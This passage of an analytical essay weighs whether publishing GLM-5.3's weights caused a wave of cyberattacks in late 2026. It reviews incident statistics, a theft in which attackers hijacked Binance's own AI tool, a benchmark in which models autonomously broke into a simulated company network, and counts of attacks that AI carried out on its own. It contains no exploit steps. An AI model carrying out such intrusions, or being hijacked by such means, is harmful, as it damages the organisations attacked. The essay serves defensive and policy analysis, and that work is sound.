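| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | Its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

On 29 October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. One ransomware gang was so busy that it asked a victim to wait when they wanted to pay.

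These firms sell emergency help, so they benefit when customers are worried. The companies that declined to give figures may also have had quieter months. But most of the increases are too large to dismiss, and the usual return of ransomware gangs after the summer can't explain them, because the comparison is with October 2025.

Some of the extra work came from fear and confusion. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes how one firm spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work. Investigations have also become larger. Palo Alto Networks told Axios that cases one consultant could once handle now need teams of 5 to 20 people. This may be why Sophos billed 23 percent more hours for the same number of incidents.

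None of these figures shows which models the attackers had. Rapid7 also says volume climbed all year, so at least part of the rise began before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. If open weights were the main cause, one would expect a sharper change from September, and monthly figures from each firm would show whether that happened.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-backed group (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism reported in November, the thieves prepared for months, holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

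The tool was one of Binance's own. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft is weak evidence that the thieves also used a powerful hacking model, because fake job interviews are an old trick and hijacking a company's AI tool doesn't necessarily require having a capable model.

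None of these steps required open weights, though the thieves could have used them for routine work. GLM-5.3 is also an unlikely starting point, because months of preparation for a theft in late October must have begun before its weights were published or very soon afterwards. A state-backed group is also the kind of attacker that Commey expects to find a substitute for a restricted model. The practical lesson for companies is to limit what their own AI tools can reach, because neither safeguards on frontier models nor a delay in publishing weights would do that for them.

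Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies have a very long history of being hacked, so the industry is a poor guide to whether AI is causing new kinds of harm. Even a theft this large is therefore weak evidence that the disaster people predicted in April has happened.

### What Lambert retracted and what he kept

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. His main evidence was that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

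A month without an obvious catastrophe is weak evidence against the severe warnings. Suppose someone in August gave the warnings a 50 percent chance of being right and thought that, if they were right, there was a 40 percent chance of an obvious catastrophe by the end of November. If none happened by then, that person's confidence in the warnings should fall to about 38 percent. After only one month it should fall by less, because criminals need time to learn a new tool and victims need time to notice a break-in.

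On 30 October Lambert partly changed his mind. He now described a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for it. He said he should have been more specific, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse. He still largely stood by the earlier article, though he was nervous about it and noted that he isn't a security expert. He wrote that the damage so far had been confined to organisations that run large digital products, and he thinks people are good at muddling through.

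He also argued that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit, for instance, works only on people who visit the attacker's website. This is true, but criminals are already good at luring people to websites. His suggestion that the strain on responders looks like "the system working" is less convincing. It fits the volunteers and companies who rushed to patch PHP, but not the responders who turned victims away because they had run out of capacity.

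Global Rift reports that on 1 December Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed "some data compromise" on Canada's federal networks after unauthorised activity that apparently involved AI tools. It isn't clear which tools were used.

Lambert claims more broadly that open models "are providing balance" between attack and defence. His April article gives some reasons to believe this. Strong open models help outsiders judge how dangerous a restricted model is, and he thought it untenable for the world to depend on one private company to assess the security of its infrastructure. He also wondered whether organisations could adapt open models to secure their own software.

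Z.ai's scans and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in are examples of open models helping defenders. But in the PHP case, defenders got what they needed from a closed model, because OpenAI gave open-source projects access. The claim is therefore most plausible for defenders whom the American companies exclude or cut off, as happened to some foreign organisations in June. To show that open models help defence more than attack overall, Lambert would need to compare the flaws people fixed because of them with the attacks people carried out using them. Fasano and colleagues also expect benefits for defenders, but conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do. They base this conclusion on capability tests, which don't measure how much attackers have used the model.

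### How far attackers have changed their methods

Some attackers now let AI carry out much of an attack. *The Offensive Frontier* (August 2026), by the American consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen, lists a few real cases. In the most recent, attackers with suspected links to China reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country.

Booz Allen also had 18 American and Chinese models attack a realistic company network and scored them from the network's logs. All but one broke in. Four gained full control of the network, but only Claude Mythos met the standard for completing the whole attack. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026), a security writer, takes that standard to mean succeeding reliably. He notes that a second model, GPT-6 Astra, met it in an update less than a week later, and that GLM-5.2 sometimes completed the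 whole attack. GLM-5.2 had stalled at step 11 of 32 in AISI's larger test, so Booz Allen's network may have been easier or its agent software better. Sanabria also criticizes the results for omitting costs, and he assumes that nobody was defending the network.

The best count of real attacks is probably *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports.

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | AI did much of the attack itself |
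|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The right-hand column counts attacks that AI ran alone or semi-autonomously. The rise is steep, but some of it could come from journalists and security firms paying more attention. The database includes scams that use faked voices or video as well as network intrusions. Only 57 of its 289 entries since 2023 have two or more independent publishers, and its compilers grade about half the entries as confirmed.

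Company reports suggest that the attacks are also getting faster and broader. According to EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026), the security firm CrowdStrike documented activity aimed at more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Knutsson's *AI-powered cyberattacks fuel 'Black October' fears* (2026) reports that Microsoft described attackers getting into cloud systems in under three hours. They used automated tools and password spraying, which exploits a very old weakness by trying a few common passwords on many accounts.

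Sanabria thinks this is typical. Writing in mid-September, he saw good evidence that criminals use AI for phishing, copying websites and some parts of an attack, but little evidence that they regularly use it to create exploits for unknown flaws. Opportunistic criminals want easy money, and they can still exploit flaws that are several years old. Verizon's figures on unpatched flaws make this plausible. Experts in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) argue that well-established security measures can largely control the threat.

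The two sets of evidence are compatible. AI can increase the number of attacks by doing routine work cheaply, even if the attacks themselves stay simple. That would explain why Rapid7 saw more low-level break-ins while severe ones stayed level. Simple attacks also limit what defenders gain from a head start, because finding new flaws early doesn't protect a company that hasn't installed the patches for old ones. Sanabria's observation predates Black October, though, and he expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job.

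### How to tell who is ahead

The number of disclosed flaws is a poor indicator of whether defenders kept their lead, because it rises when defenders search harder. An observer needs to know both the share and the number of serious flaws that attackers find first. Suppose that defenders are first to find 90 serious flaws in one month and attackers are first to find 10. A year later, with better tools, the monthly figures are 380 and 20. Disclosures have roughly quadrupled and the attackers' share has fallen from 10 to 5 percent, but attackers have twice as many flaws to use that defenders don't know about.

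Five other measures are more informative:

| Measure | What it would show if defenders were ahead | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks before a patch exists | Their number falls | In 2025, the first attack came seven days before disclosure on average; Sanabria saw no rise in the use of unknown flaws by mid-September 2026 |
| Time from patch to first attack | It is longer than most users take to update | Hours for PHP |
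| Share of systems updated | Most update within days | A median of 43 days for companies, in data that end in October 2025 |
| Losses | They fall relative to the number of attacks | $6.3 billion in the Binance theft alone |
| Who found each flaw first | Usually defenders | Defenders for PHP, as far as OpenAI knows |

The averages from Mandiant and Verizon cover the period before GLM-5.3, so they are useful mainly as a baseline for the months after August 2026. Total losses depend so heavily on a few huge thefts that one year's total is a poor measure of what ordinary companies lose. The median loss per victim would be a better measure.

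The figure for time to first attack is based on famous cases, which are probably faster than average. But PHP wasn't the only such case. In September, CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency team, passed on a report that attackers had begun exploiting a critical flaw in WordPress, a program for building websites, within hours of its disclosure. In both cases, the known attacks began after disclosure, which suggests that defenders were ahead in finding the flaws but fell behind in installing the fixes. One would also expect this result if a head start gave software makers early access to models but most website owners still updated at their usual speed.

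The most important missing fact for judging open weights is which model the attackers used. *AI Hacking Incidents* has no model name for 170 of its 289 entries. The entries that do have one are probably a biased sample, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can see and report misuse of their own services, while nobody is watching a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server. Investigators sometimes recover an attacker's prompts or software. If they routinely published the model's name, it would be much easier to tell whether publishing weights had changed anything.
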